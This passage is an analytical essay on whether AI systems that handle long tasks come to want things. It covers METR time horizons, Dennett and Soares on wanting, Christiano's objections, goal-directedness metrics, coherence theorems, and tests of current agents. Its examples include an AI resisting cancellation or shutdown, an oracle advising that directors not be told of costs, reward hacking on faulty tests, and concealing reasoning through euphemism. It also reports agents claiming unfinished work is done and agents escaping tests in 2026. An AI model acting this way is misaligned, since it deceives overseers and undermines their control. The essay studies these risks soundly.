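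Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such figures that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. For newer models, some forecasters estimate a METR horizon from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Naam calculates that, at 80% reliability, those estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for matching models and 41 times Google's. For the best models of 1 September 2026, the extrapolated 80% horizon is 26.7 hours, or 133 times OpenAI's internal figure, which is therefore about 12 minutes.

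A horizon of 12 minutes can be consistent with 46% success on tasks of two to four hours if the curve is shallow. If we take three hours as the typical length, the two figures imply a β of about 0.4, compared with 0.6 in the invented example above. Success at work then falls slowly as tasks get longer, but it isn't very high even on short tasks. Length matters less there, and the kind of task matters more, as OpenAI's spread from 79% to 25% also suggests.

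Naam's multiples probably exaggerate the gap, though. They compare workplace results with an extrapolation into a range that METR's older suite could not measure reliably. Some workplace tasks may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If 15% are, a model must succeed at 94% of the possible tasks to succeed at 80% overall. In the invented example, this lowers the 80% horizon from 3.2 hours to about 40 minutes with no change in the model's ability. Anthropic, whose models might be ahead, has not published comparable data.

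METR agrees with Naam on the direction of the gap. It found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when people, rather than a program, judge the whole piece of work. Code that passes every automatic test may still not be good enough to accept into a product.

The dispute over growth is less settled. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted. Yet a rise from 23% to 46% in seven months is large. With a β between 0.4 and 0.6, it corresponds to a horizon that doubles every three to four months, close to METR's rate. This rough calculation assumes that researchers handed over the same mix of tasks in October as in March, which may not be true. But it suggests that agents' ability to do long tasks some of the time is improving much faster than their reliability.

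### Unattended work and goals

A 16-hour horizon is good evidence that a system can follow a plan through many dependent steps, at least when the instructions are clear and a program can check the result. Working alone for months requires more. The 228 tasks behind the horizons in the table take a person about 30 hours at most, though the November update added much longer ones. The table's tasks are also self-contained and well specified, whereas during a project of several months, a customer may change the specification or a colleague may leave the company. Chen and colleagues describe agents that lose track of an earlier decision, declare a half-finished job done or drift from the goal they were given. Such an error might spoil one run in ten on an afternoon's task and nearly every run on a six-month project. If each week of work carried an independent 10% chance of a fatal error, only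 about 6% of 26-week projects would avoid one.

Each of METR's runs starts with a fresh instruction and ends with a score, so a time horizon cannot show whether a system keeps the same goal from one task to the next. Suppose one system aims to do whatever the instruction asks, while another aims for good scores in every task and uses the instruction to work out how to get them. On a well-built task, both would do the same things and get the same horizon. As in the accounting project, an experimenter would learn more about a system's goals by cancelling the request halfway through than by catching it cheating.

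## What it means for an AI system to want something

Whether cancelling a project would reveal an AI system's goals depends on what counts as a goal, which has no agreed definition. In *Math for AI Safety*, which invites mathematicians to work on such problems, Levine (2026) puts a thermostat, a chess engine and a human on a scale of increasing agency. The thermostat holds a temperature, the engine plans many moves towards checkmate, and the person chooses goals, revises them and may pursue them for decades. Levine asks what exactly increases along this scale, and leaves the question open until "goal" and "belief" have precise definitions.

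People use "want" in several senses. Some concern only behaviour, others concern what happens inside the system, and one concerns feelings. The choice of sense rarely changes whether a person or a rock counts as wanting something, but it does matter for language models.

### Behaviour that points at an outcome

In Soares's behaviourist sense, wanting an outcome means only that a system keeps reaching it despite obstacles. A blender that fetches its own apples begins to want them in this sense. A good chess program wants checkmate within the game, because it checkmates its opponent whatever the opponent tries. This kind of wanting increases with the range of obstacles the system can overcome.

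In *Intentional Systems* (1971), the philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. A repairman can trace the electricity through the circuits, and a programmer can work through the program's instructions. An opponent who can do neither asks which move would be best for a player that wants to win and knows the position. Dennett called this third method the intentional stance. It was often the only practical way to predict the best chess programs, and it worked whether or not the machine was conscious.

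An observer who takes the intentional stance towards a system assumes that it is rational, works out what it ought to believe and desire in its situation, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those desires. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues that a system has a desire if that desire is part of the most predictive account of its behaviour, and that there is nothing more to having one.

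One objection is that a lectern would then have desires too. If we say it wants above all to stay where it is, we correctly predict that it won't move. Dennett answered that this desire adds nothing to our predictions, since everyone already knew the lectern would stay put. In contrast, if a woman answers the telephone and learns that her husband is coming home early, bringing the boss to dinner and buying wine on the way, a listener can predict that a car will arrive within the hour with two people and a bottle in it. Predicting that from physics alone would take an impossible amount of calculation.

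*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds a stricter condition, that only an aim unites the different things a system does. A thermostat fails because a single mechanism explains everything it does, so talk of wants is unnecessary. An animal looks for food in many different ways, prompted by different senses, and only the aim of getting food unites them. An AI agent that edits code, searches the web and emails a supplier to get one result would also meet this condition.

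As Dennett accepted, a system's past behaviour often fits more than one account of its goals and beliefs. Levine notes that it is impossible to infer both from behaviour alone without further assumptions. Levine's example of false beliefs is a delivery drone that sets a pizza down on a highway because its map is wrong. A drone with an accurate map and the goal of blocking traffic would do the same. To tell the two apart, somebody would have to correct the map and watch the next delivery.

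### Acting differently when effects change

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) gives a causal definition of agents as systems that would adapt how they act if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock that happens to block a pipe perfectly would stay the same if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent.

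The main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. If it chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30.

If the ice gets worse and the mouse slips 75% of the time, the two chances swap, and the best way to reach the right-hand square is to head left. A mouse that wants the cheese will learn to head left over repeated trials, while a mouse that merely has a habit of heading right will keep heading right. Nobody could have told the two mice apart on the original ice.

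A thermostat fails this test. Levine imagines connecting one to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns the air conditioner on, which makes the room colder. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. They take the same view of most systems trained by reinforcement learning, because the training process adapts but the finished network does not.

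That verdict fits today's language-model agents less well. Their weights are usually fixed after training too, but the scaffold feeds the results of the model's actions back to it. If a command that used to copy files starts deleting them, the model can detect the change and switch to another command. This is adaptation within a single run, as the definition requires.

### Aims inside the system, and felt desire

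A more demanding account of wanting requires an inner state that represents the aim and drives the action. On this view, when someone goes to the kitchen to make tea, their desire for tea and their belief about where the kettle is cause them to go. Successfully predicting what they do by assuming they want tea is only evidence that they have the desire.

To apply this account to a neural network, researchers would have to find a pattern of internal activity that represents an outcome, then show that changing the pattern changes what the system pursues. Levine describes a similar result for refusals. In several publicly released chat models, one direction in the network's internal activity predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and researchers can turn refusal on or off by adding or subtracting that direction. Refusal is a behaviour rather than a goal, but convincing evidence of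 a goal would also have to include both prediction and intervention.

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that goals have such a recognisable form. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. This is weak evidence against inner goals in general. Networks that do the same job can have very different weights, and the refusal research examined activity on particular inputs rather than weights. They also cite a study in which cells in mouse brains tracked the animal's progress through a task. The mice could reach a goal without representing it explicitly, so a search for an explicit representation might find nothing.

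The behavioural and inner accounts should conflict less as systems become more capable. Dennett observed that a simple thermostat's inner states are about room temperature only because someone attached it to a boiler. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train if it were attached to other equipment. But if engineers gave it eyes to spot shivering people, some knowledge of geography, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer, its inner workings would become so specialised that they would suit little besides heating a room. So a system whose behaviour shows a rich set of desires probably has much internal structure that corresponds to them.

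Forecasts of risk and growth don't require an AI to feel desire, such as hunger or longing. *Resources for Chapter 3*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, claims only that an AI "will behave as though it wants things", whether or not it has feelings like a person's. Computational Complexity's *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a sceptical review of the book, accepts that a clever sentient AI intent on destroying humanity could succeed, but questions whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences. Sentience doesn't settle that question. In the accounting project, a system that kept the cancelled application open would cause the firm the same trouble whether or not it felt anything.

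### Aims that a new prompt replaces

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano objected to Soares's sense of "wanting" in the discussion under *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*. Suppose a system is very good at working out which action would produce the most X. Christiano would then ask it which action would produce the most Y. If it still steers towards X, it wants X in a way that matters, but if it turns to Y just as readily, its user can change what it wants by rewriting the prompt. The usual case for alarm assumes that people can neither control nor test what a system wants, so Christiano thought it misleading to rest that case on a definition that any instruction-following chatbot meets.

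Another participant replied that a system that wants whatever its prompt asks for still wants something, and that whether people can see and control its wants is a separate question. The participant agreed that a system with visible and replaceable aims would be very safe, so the disagreement is partly about words. The definition still matters, because someone can show that a system wants something in Soares's sense and then draw conclusions that hold only for aims that persist when the system is given a new instruction.

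The aim of doing what the instruction asks is an awkward case, because it persists through every change of instruction. It is harmless if the system just follows its current instruction, since the system then has no reason to prefer one instruction to another. A system that aimed to complete as many instructions as possible would benefit from getting easy ones and from stopping anyone who tried to cancel a job it had nearly finished. The two systems might behave identically for months, but a user's change of mind can frustrate only the second system's aim.

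A goal set by a prompt doesn't have to come from the user. Levine mentions that in the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, hundreds of AI agents adopted a goal that another AI agent gave them.

Aims also differ in how long they last and how much of the world they cover. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay compared some human desires to an apple-pie business that forms while pies are profitable and dissolves when they aren't, without trying to preserve itself. While it lasts, though, the business works hard to get around obstacles, and a temporary aim can likewise cause damage before it ends. Narrow scope also limits damage. Another participant pointed out that a chess program, whose aim covers only the game, does nothing to stop a person who flips over the board.

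### Scoring goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a numerical score, which measures how much better than chance we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal.

In their simplest case, a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and moves towards it 80% of the time. Let U be 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. The hypothesis that the mouse pursues U predicts each action a with probability

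P(a) = e^(βU(a)) / Σ e^(βU(a′)),

where the sum covers all the available actions a′. The number β describes how reliably the mouse acts on its aim. At β = 0 it moves at random, and as β grows it goes for the cheese more and more consistently. Including β lets a clumsy mouse count as pursuing cheese. The method picks the β that predicts the mouse best, which here is ln 2, or about 0.69, because that gives a probability of exactly 0.8 for moving towards the cheese.

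The next step is to average the logarithm of the probability that the hypothesis gave to what the mouse did:

0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50.

A coin flip gives each move a probability of 0.5, and ln 0.5 = −0.69. The score is the difference, −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, since its behaviour is just as clearly connected with cheese.

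The score can also express Christiano's distinction. Suppose a robot mouse is told "fetch the cheese" in half the trials and "avoid the cheese" in the other half. An obedient robot goes to the cheese in only half the trials, so the hypothesis that it pursues cheese predicts no better than chance and scores 0, while the hypothesis that it follows the instruction scores 0.69. For a robot that goes to the cheese regardless of the instruction, the scores are reversed. If the experimenters always said "fetch", both hypotheses would score 0.69 for both robots. MacDermott and colleagues point out more generally that a measure of how goal-directed an instruction-following system is has to take the instruction into account.

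One experiment shows how behaviour can suggest the wrong aim. A simulated agent had to cross a windy grid to a goal region while avoiding a cliff, and the researchers enlarged the region from one square to four. The score for the agent's actual goal fell as the goal got easier, because more ways of moving would have reached it by accident. When the researchers searched for the goal that best fitted the agent's behaviour, the score stayed high, because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares and so appeared to be aiming only for those.

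It is also hard to tell from a short test how far ahead a system's goal reaches. MacDermott and colleagues proved that if a system's actions can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards tomorrow as towards next week. An experimenter can therefore detect a long-range goal in a day, but might easily mistake it for a short-range one.

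The score depends heavily on which outcomes the experimenter measures. Any system that always responds to a situation in the same way gets a perfect score for the aim of producing exactly its own actions, so scoring a language model on the text it outputs is uninformative. If the system is pursuing something that nobody measured, its score may be misleadingly low. The calculation also requires running the system many times and may become impractical in complicated settings.

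Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. A mouse could be described as wanting cheese, this brand of cheese, or an end to its hunger, and they think a score describes only how well the chosen model fits the system. Dennett would partly agree, since he thinks anyone is free to choose the intentional stance, but he holds that how well it then predicts is an objective fact. A forecaster can often ignore the finer distinctions until circumstances make them affect behavior. A mouse that wants any cheese and a mouse that wants only cheddar behave alike until the cheddar runs out. Likewise, AI systems with different aims can behave alike until the accounting project is cancelled.

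### Where the senses disagree

The table applies these senses of "want" to five cases. It leaves out felt desire, which the employee has but nobody knows how to test for in a language model.

| System | Steers past obstacles? | Do desires help to predict it? | Adapts if its actions have new effects? | Does an inner state represent and drive the aim? | Does the aim survive a new instruction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
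| Thermostat | Barely; it copes with an open window | A little | Not without its designers | The dial setting, at a stretch | No, turning the dial replaces it |
| Chess engine | Yes, on the board | Yes | Only if someone gives it the new rules | Yes, its score for each position | Yes, it cannot take on another aim |
| Model told to pursue X, then Y | Yes, towards X and then Y | Yes | Often, if it sees the results | Unknown without looking inside | X should not, but a tendency to obey does |
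| Model playing a character | Yes, while the role lasts | Yes, the character's desires | Often, if it sees the results | It may represent the character's aim only to play the part | Not if the role ends with the prompt |
| Employee following orders | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | The ordered aim does not, but private aims do |

The model told to pursue X and then Y could do far more damage than the chess engine, even though only the engine's aim clearly stays the same whatever it is told. An aim that is both persistent and wide in scope is more worrying than an aim with only one of those properties.

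When a model plays a character, we can predict its behavior from both the character's desires and the user's request. If a user asks it to play a ruthless trader, we can predict its next line from the trader's desires, and we can predict from the user's request that it will drop the role when the scene ends. One participant in the discussion of Soares's essay argued that the character could still be dangerous. A model may have no preferences of its own and yet simulate someone who has strong ones. If a scaffold carries out the character's decisions, the fact that another prompt would have produced a different character offers little protection.

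An employee can have both kinds of aim, those a manager assigns and those of their own. A manager can move an accountant from one project to another in a morning, and the accountant will work round obstacles on either. Throughout, the accountant still wants a salary and a good reputation, which is usually why they work hard and also why they might hide a mistake. A long-horizon oracle would have to work as persistently as the accountant on whatever it was assigned, without any such private aim behind the work.

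## Whether long-horizon ability requires goals

An accountant who works equally hard on every assigned project usually has private reasons for doing so. Soares doubts that an AI system could be as persistent without wanting something. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* answers people who had noticed that language models don't seem to want much, and who asked when those expecting "agents" would change their minds. Soares replies that the models' weakness at long tasks and their lack of wants are more or less the same fact. To imagine an AI that gets good at long tasks without starting to act as though it wants things is to imagine "a contradiction", or at least an extreme surprise. The argument has five steps:

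1. A long task in an open world runs into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To succeed anyway, a system has to return to the same target after each obstacle.
3. A system that does this wants the target in the behaviourist sense.
4. The target need not be the one its makers trained it on or the one its user asked for.
5. Such a system treats an attempt to shut it down as one more obstacle.

The alarm comes from the last two steps, since a long-horizon oracle that acts could fit the first three.

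### How much correction a long task needs

Arithmetic supports the claim that a system has to keep returning to its target. Suppose a task has 500 steps, a system gets each step right 99% of the time, and a single wrong step ruins the result. The chance that all 500 go right is 0.99^500, or about 0.7%. Now suppose the system notices every failed step and retries it once. A step then fails only if both attempts fail, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The chance of finishing the task rises to 0.9999^500, or about 95%.

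Most of this gain depends on detecting the failures. A system that detects 90% of failures finishes the task 58% of the time, while one that detects 50% finishes it 8% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first, which is often untrue. If a tax authority's website rejects a file because the required format has changed, sending the same file again won't help. The system has to work out what went wrong and try something else. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* offers some early evidence that this skill matters. It hypothesizes that persistence, dexterity and adaptability underlie long autonomous work, and tests each with simple generated puzzles. Scores on one adaptability test, based on developmental psychology, correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, in which models repair faults in real software.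 But models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others, so the correlation doesn't show that adaptability causes the success.

None of this shows whether the system is correcting its errors to fulfil the user's request, get a high score or pursue some aim of its own. The 95% figure would be the same in each case. Software that downloads a film also corrects errors, by checking each piece of data and requesting damaged pieces again, and people don't take this as a sign that it has goals of its own.

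If long tasks did make AI systems consistently pursue a wrong goal, we might expect them to fail in much the same way each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, looked for this by giving models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30. They divided each model's error into bias, a consistent lean towards a particular wrong result, and variance, inconsistency between attempts. For every leading model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, variance made up a larger share of the error when the model reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more consistent than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions their errors were just as inconsistent or more so. They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a wrong goal.

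This is weaker evidence against Soares than it looks, because variance can make up a larger share of a model's error even as both kinds of error fall. Suppose a model's total error drops from 40 points, 20 of them variance, to 10 points, 8 of them variance. The variance share rises from 50% to 80%, although the model has become much more reliable. Soares's claim is also about systems that succeed at long tasks, while the models in these experiments date from 2025 and often failed at them. Finally, a model's failures could look random if it pursued an aim that nobody measured and took a different route each time.

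### Two meanings of "want"

Christiano thinks Soares's argument changes the meaning of "want" halfway through. He would test a system by asking it for X and then for Y, and he calls it a "sleight of hand" to go from wants that a new prompt can replace to an AI that undermines its overseers' tests and safety measures.

Christiano expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things, but for a reason that has little to do with task length. He argues that a system that gets high reward in a wide variety of settings is particularly likely to want reward itself, something that consistently goes with reward, or something that getting reward helps it achieve. He thinks this is much closer to a tautology than Soares's claim is.

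For example, developers might train a model on thousands of programming tasks and reward it when its code passes an automatic check. In nearly every task, the same actions do what the user asked and pass the check. In the few tasks where the check is faulty, a model that aims to pass it gets the reward and a model that aims to help the user may not, so training pushes towards passing the check. A model could pick up this aim from ten-minute tasks, while another could learn to plan for months without picking it up if its developers scored its work accurately enough.

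A forecaster would watch for different evidence under each explanation. If Soares is right, longer time horizons are themselves a warning. If Christiano is right, every new model provides some evidence, whatever its time horizon, and the most informative cases are those where scoring well conflicts with doing what was asked.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who broadly shares Soares's view, replied that control is a separate question, to be asked once it is established that the ability to do long tasks goes with wanting. This is a reasonable way to use the word "wanting", but it means that establishing the link would tell us little about risk. If the wants of a system that does long tasks could be either replaceable or fixed, a forecaster who knows only that it can do long tasks doesn't know whether to worry.

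Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher in the discussion, saw reason to think that people could control the goals of 2023's language-model agents, because people had written the prompts and scaffolds that made the agents persistent and could read the agents' intermediate goals in their written reasoning. He added that this would no longer hold if most of an agent's power came from a lot of reinforcement learning. Developers have since moved some way in that direction. Kokotajlo was already working on what happens when the written reasoning stops being reliable, for example because a model uses euphemisms when it considers whether its aims differ from its makers'.

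### Asking an oracle again at every step

Greenblatt also asked why a user couldn't ask an AI, at each point in time, which action would maximise the expected value of X. In the accounting project, a script could ask an oracle every morning, "Given everything so far, what is the best next action for getting the software approved by the deadline?" An employee or a scaffold then takes that action and records the result. When the authority changes its invoice format in the third month, the change goes into the record, and the oracle's next answer is to rewrite the invoice module. From the outside, the whole arrangement adapts to obstacles for six months, although the oracle only answers one question at a time.

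The firm can test whether the oracle or the loop has the goal by changing the question. Suppose the directors cancel the project and someone edits the script to ask for the best way to withdraw the application. If the oracle has no goals of its own, its next answer is a sound plan for withdrawal. In that case, the goal of getting approval was in the standing question, so it belonged to the loop as a whole rather than the oracle. If the answers still favour approval, perhaps by recommending a withdrawal letter with an error that makes it invalid, the goal is in the oracle. If the employees follow only the answers they like, neither has the goal, because the employees are deciding what to pursue.

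Raymond D makes a similar point about chess in a comment on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a post announcing a proposal by Yoshua Bengio's team for a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts without acting. The proposal counts a chess player as goal-directed but doesn't count a classifier as goal-directed. Raymond D objects that an AI that classifies chess moves by quality becomes a chess player as soon as somebody labels its outputs "moves".

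A defender of the proposal replied that a system becomes an agent because of how people create it, not how they use its answers. On this view, training is more likely to produce a dangerous agent the more it depends on outcomes, the longer the period over which developers measure them, and the more of the world lies between the system and the result. Training a system for years on a company's share price would rank highest in risk. Reinforcement learning on the language models of the time ranked much lower, and training that scores only the output itself ranked lowest. So two oracles could answer the same daily question about the accounting software and still differ in risk, if one learned from whether whole projects succeeded and the other from reviewers' ratings of single answers.

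Another participant thought that, because agency is useful, a system from the bottom of the scale would probably need more computing power to reach the same ability, but that the extra computing power might itself produce some agency. The participant didn't know how large the net effect would be.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Soares's co-author, had argued earlier, in *Dreams of Friendliness*, that even a system that only answers questions needs goals to decide how to think. He thought it would have to plan what to learn, choose an answer from all possible responses and improve its own code. Language models have weakened this argument, because a training algorithm now does much of that work, and a model in pre-training doesn't choose what it learns. An oracle that searches the web before answering does have to decide what to look for, but its goal can be to find the answer, and that goal can end once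 it has given one.

Even if the oracle has no goals, the loop can work against cancellation. Suppose costs have risen by the fourth month. The chance that the directors cancel the project is 20% if they hear about the increase and 5% if they don't. A project that goes ahead has a 90% chance of approval. The overall chance of approval is therefore 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% if the directors are told and 0.95 × 0.9 = 85.5% if they aren't. An oracle that answers the question exactly as asked will recommend keeping quiet. It would plan the withdrawal just as readily if asked, but cancellation counts as an obstacle as long as the question is only about approval.

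The firm can fix this by asking for the best action that keeps the directors fully informed and free to stop the project. An employee who carries out the answers can also refuse to hide the costs, but that safeguard is lost if a scaffold carries out every answer before anyone reads it.

John Wentworth makes a much more general version of this argument in *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue between two AI safety researchers. He considers a list of all possible plans for curing cancer, ranked by how likely they are to work, and expects most of the workable ones to involve acquiring power and resources, usually in ways hostile to human values. Human values are complicated, so few effective plans would respect them by chance. Searching for an effective plan is therefore dangerous whether an agent or an oracle does it. A researcher could read the oracle's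 plans and reject the bad ones, but might miss some, and might have to read a huge number before finding a good one.

Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected that the argument has the same structure whatever the task. It clearly fails for beating a chess grandmaster, and Ngo was willing to grant that it works for taking over the galaxy, but it doesn't show whether it works for curing cancer. People are badly adapted to many kinds of abstract thinking, which is why computers beat us at chess so easily. Ngo asked why systems less agentic than people couldn't also beat us at curing cancer.

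One reply was that a task's danger depends on how hard it is and how closely it involves the real world. Founding a billion-dollar company is hard and closely involves the real world, while a mathematical problem can be extremely hard but isolated from it. Ngo asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty rather than at half or ten times that level. Another participant admitted that nobody knew the exact threshold.

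### Whether efficient behaviour implies a goal

Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent that acts efficiently must have goals. Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives the example of someone with circular preferences, who would rather be in San Francisco than Berkeley, in a third city than San Francisco, and in Berkeley than the third city. This person could spend time and money on taxis forever without ending up any better off. Any consistent ranking of the cities prevents this, whichever city comes first.

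The usual argument goes further and holds that an agent will sometimes choose a strategy that is worse by its own standards unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. That means giving each outcome a number, weighting it by the outcome's probability, and choosing the action with the highest total. Its proponents reason that advanced AI won't choose strategies that are worse by its own standards, so it will maximise expected utility. They typically add that it will therefore pursue goals, seek power and resist shutdown.

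Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no theorem supports the first step. The best-known candidate is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved that we can represent an agent as maximising expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
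- Independence: mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse a preference.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

The theorem doesn't involve self-defeating strategies. Other theorems that people cite do, but they either concern only the agent's beliefs or assume completeness and transitivity.

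Thornley attacks the completeness condition. A person might be unable to choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them choose the egg. If they still can't choose with the dollar added, they have what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and no utility function can represent their preferences.

A person can prevent a trader from exploiting the gap by never taking anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Suppose the trader first offers the egg with a dollar and, if the person refuses, offers a choice between the album and the egg without the dollar. Someone with no preference between egg and album might refuse the first offer and then take the egg, ending up a dollar worse off than if they had accepted the first offer. Under the policy, they take the album instead. Thornley shows that the policy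 never requires acting against a preference, provided the agent has transitive strict preferences, knows what offers are coming and can reason backwards from them.

In the discussion of *There are no coherence theorems*, one critic called the title plainly wrong and thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. But the word "theorem" matters less than the gap in the argument. An AI can avoid the known traps without having a utility function, so avoiding them doesn't show that it has one. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends the more modest claim that these arguments imply a pressure towards goals. That pressure is plausible, since developers will train out any waste they notice.

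Even a successful coherence argument would not count against a long-horizon oracle. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay pointed out that we can describe a calculator as a coherent agent, but not usefully as one that cares about anything outside its own calculations. Likewise, an oracle could be consistent about giving accurate answers, or about following its current instruction. A taxi driver who takes one passenger to Berkeley and the next to San Francisco is still consistently following instructions.

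### What broad competence proves

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of many-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The paper defines an agent as a rule that takes in a goal and the history so far and outputs an action. A goal's depth, n, is the number of subgoals the agent must achieve in sequence. The failure rate, δ, measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible one, so an agent with δ = 0.1 succeeds at least 90% as often as the best agent could.

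To see how the proof works, suppose that pressing a button opens a door with some unknown probability P. An experimenter asks the agent to pull either a red or a blue lever and then press the button 50 times. If it pulls red, it succeeds if the door opens at most k times. If it pulls blue, it succeeds if the door opens more than k times. A good agent pulls the lever with the better chance of success. If it pulls blue for every k up to 14 and red from 15 onwards, it is behaving as though P is about 15/50, or 0.3. The experimenter can recover the whole model from the agent's choices alone by repeating this for every action and every possible result.

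If P̂ is the experimenter's estimate, the theorem guarantees that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

A goal with 50 presses has depth 101, since each press adds two subgoals and the lever adds one. With P = 0.3 and δ = 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.07 of the truth. With 5,000 presses, it is within 0.007. Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one on goals with 5,000 presses must know P to within about 0.02. An agent must therefore know P more accurately to achieve longer goals, even if it is fairly unreliable.

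In contrast, Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that is perfect only at reaching goals one action away need not have learned a model of its environment. They trained agents in a small simulated world with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumptions. The model recovered from them was still accurate on average, and it became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

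*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that can't see everything and agents that choose partly at random. An agent can't avoid learning about its world by randomising its choices, though the result then requires δ below one half. Cifuentes also shows that the theorem holds for agents that are good at far fewer goals than the original version assumed.

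The theorem describes real projects imperfectly because it assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed probabilities, in which every state can be reached from every other. In the accounting project, there may be no way to return to an earlier state after a missed filing deadline.

More importantly for the long-horizon oracle, the goal in the theorem is an input. The agent must do equally well whether the experimenter asks for at most 15 openings or for more than 15. A system that always wanted the door open would fail many of these tests. The theorem is about systems that switch from X to Y on request, as in Christiano's objection. It shows that they must know how their world works, but it gives no reason to expect them to keep pursuing an old goal after they are given a new one.

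### Which premises survive

Soares's claim about obstacles holds for projects that depend on other people and institutions, but is less convincing for isolated work such as mathematics. Long tasks also need correction along the way, but the example of asking an oracle a question every day shows that a system as a whole can keep returning to a target that the AI model in it doesn't have. Calling this behavior "wanting" is a matter of definition, so we can't infer anything about danger from it.

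The claim that an AI's target may differ from the request holds only as a possibility. Soares supports it with human evolution, which shows that a selection process can produce aims other than the one it selects for, but not how often AI training will do so. Soares also thinks an AI's target is very unlikely to be exactly what its programmers intended, but coherence arguments and the world-model theorem don't support that estimate. Christiano's argument about reward gives a more specific reason to expect a mismatch, and its strength depends on how developers score their models, not on how long the tasks are.

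A system that can outwit competitors and get around a regulator's changes could probably also get around its overseers' attempts to shut it down. Long-horizon ability implies that much, but it doesn't imply that the system would try. If the system's target is the current request, and the request includes stopping when told, then evading shutdown would mean failing at the task. If the request leaves this out, the system may resist until someone changes the request. It would have a lasting reason to resist only if it had an aim that shutdown frustrates and that no instruction can replace.

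## What tests and incidents show about the goals of present systems

Researchers can change a system's instructions and watch what it does next to see whether it has a goal that no instruction replaces. Several groups did this in 2025 and 2026. In the summer of 2026, AI agents broke out of their tests and attacked real organisations, which gave investigators long records of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

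It is worrying when a system pursues a goal that nobody gave it, but the system may stop as soon as it is told to. The goal is strong evidence against the hypothesis that an oracle can do long tasks only if the system keeps pursuing it after being told not to.

### Effort towards an assigned goal

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) examines how fully models use their abilities towards a goal the user sets. A model can fail a large task because it lacks a skill or because it doesn't use a skill it has. To separate these causes, the researchers tested each model's component skills individually, estimated how well it could do on the whole task if it used those skills fully, and compared that estimate with its actual result.

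In an invented example, a model asked only to measure blocks takes enough readings to get the heights right. Measuring that well would let it pick the tallest blocks for a tower 90% of the time. But when measuring is only one step in building the tower, the model takes a single careless reading of each block and picks correctly 60% of the time. The 30-point gap comes from a lack of effort, since the model has the skill.

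The real tasks required gathering information, thinking hard and carrying out plans. Most of the models, from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, performed worse than their skills allowed, and encouraging prompts helped only moderately. So the models of early 2025 pursued even the goals people gave them rather weakly. That result is out of date for the strongest agents, some of which worked on a single task for more than a day in the incidents of 2026.

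Models can also drift towards something that isn't their goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) found that an agent coped when its surroundings were rearranged without making the task harder, and when it had to reach one goal on the way to another. But cues that looked like goals still affected its behaviour, even when they had nothing to do with the task. This is a very modest kind of unassigned aim, because the agent was closer to being distracted than to pursuing an ambition of its own.

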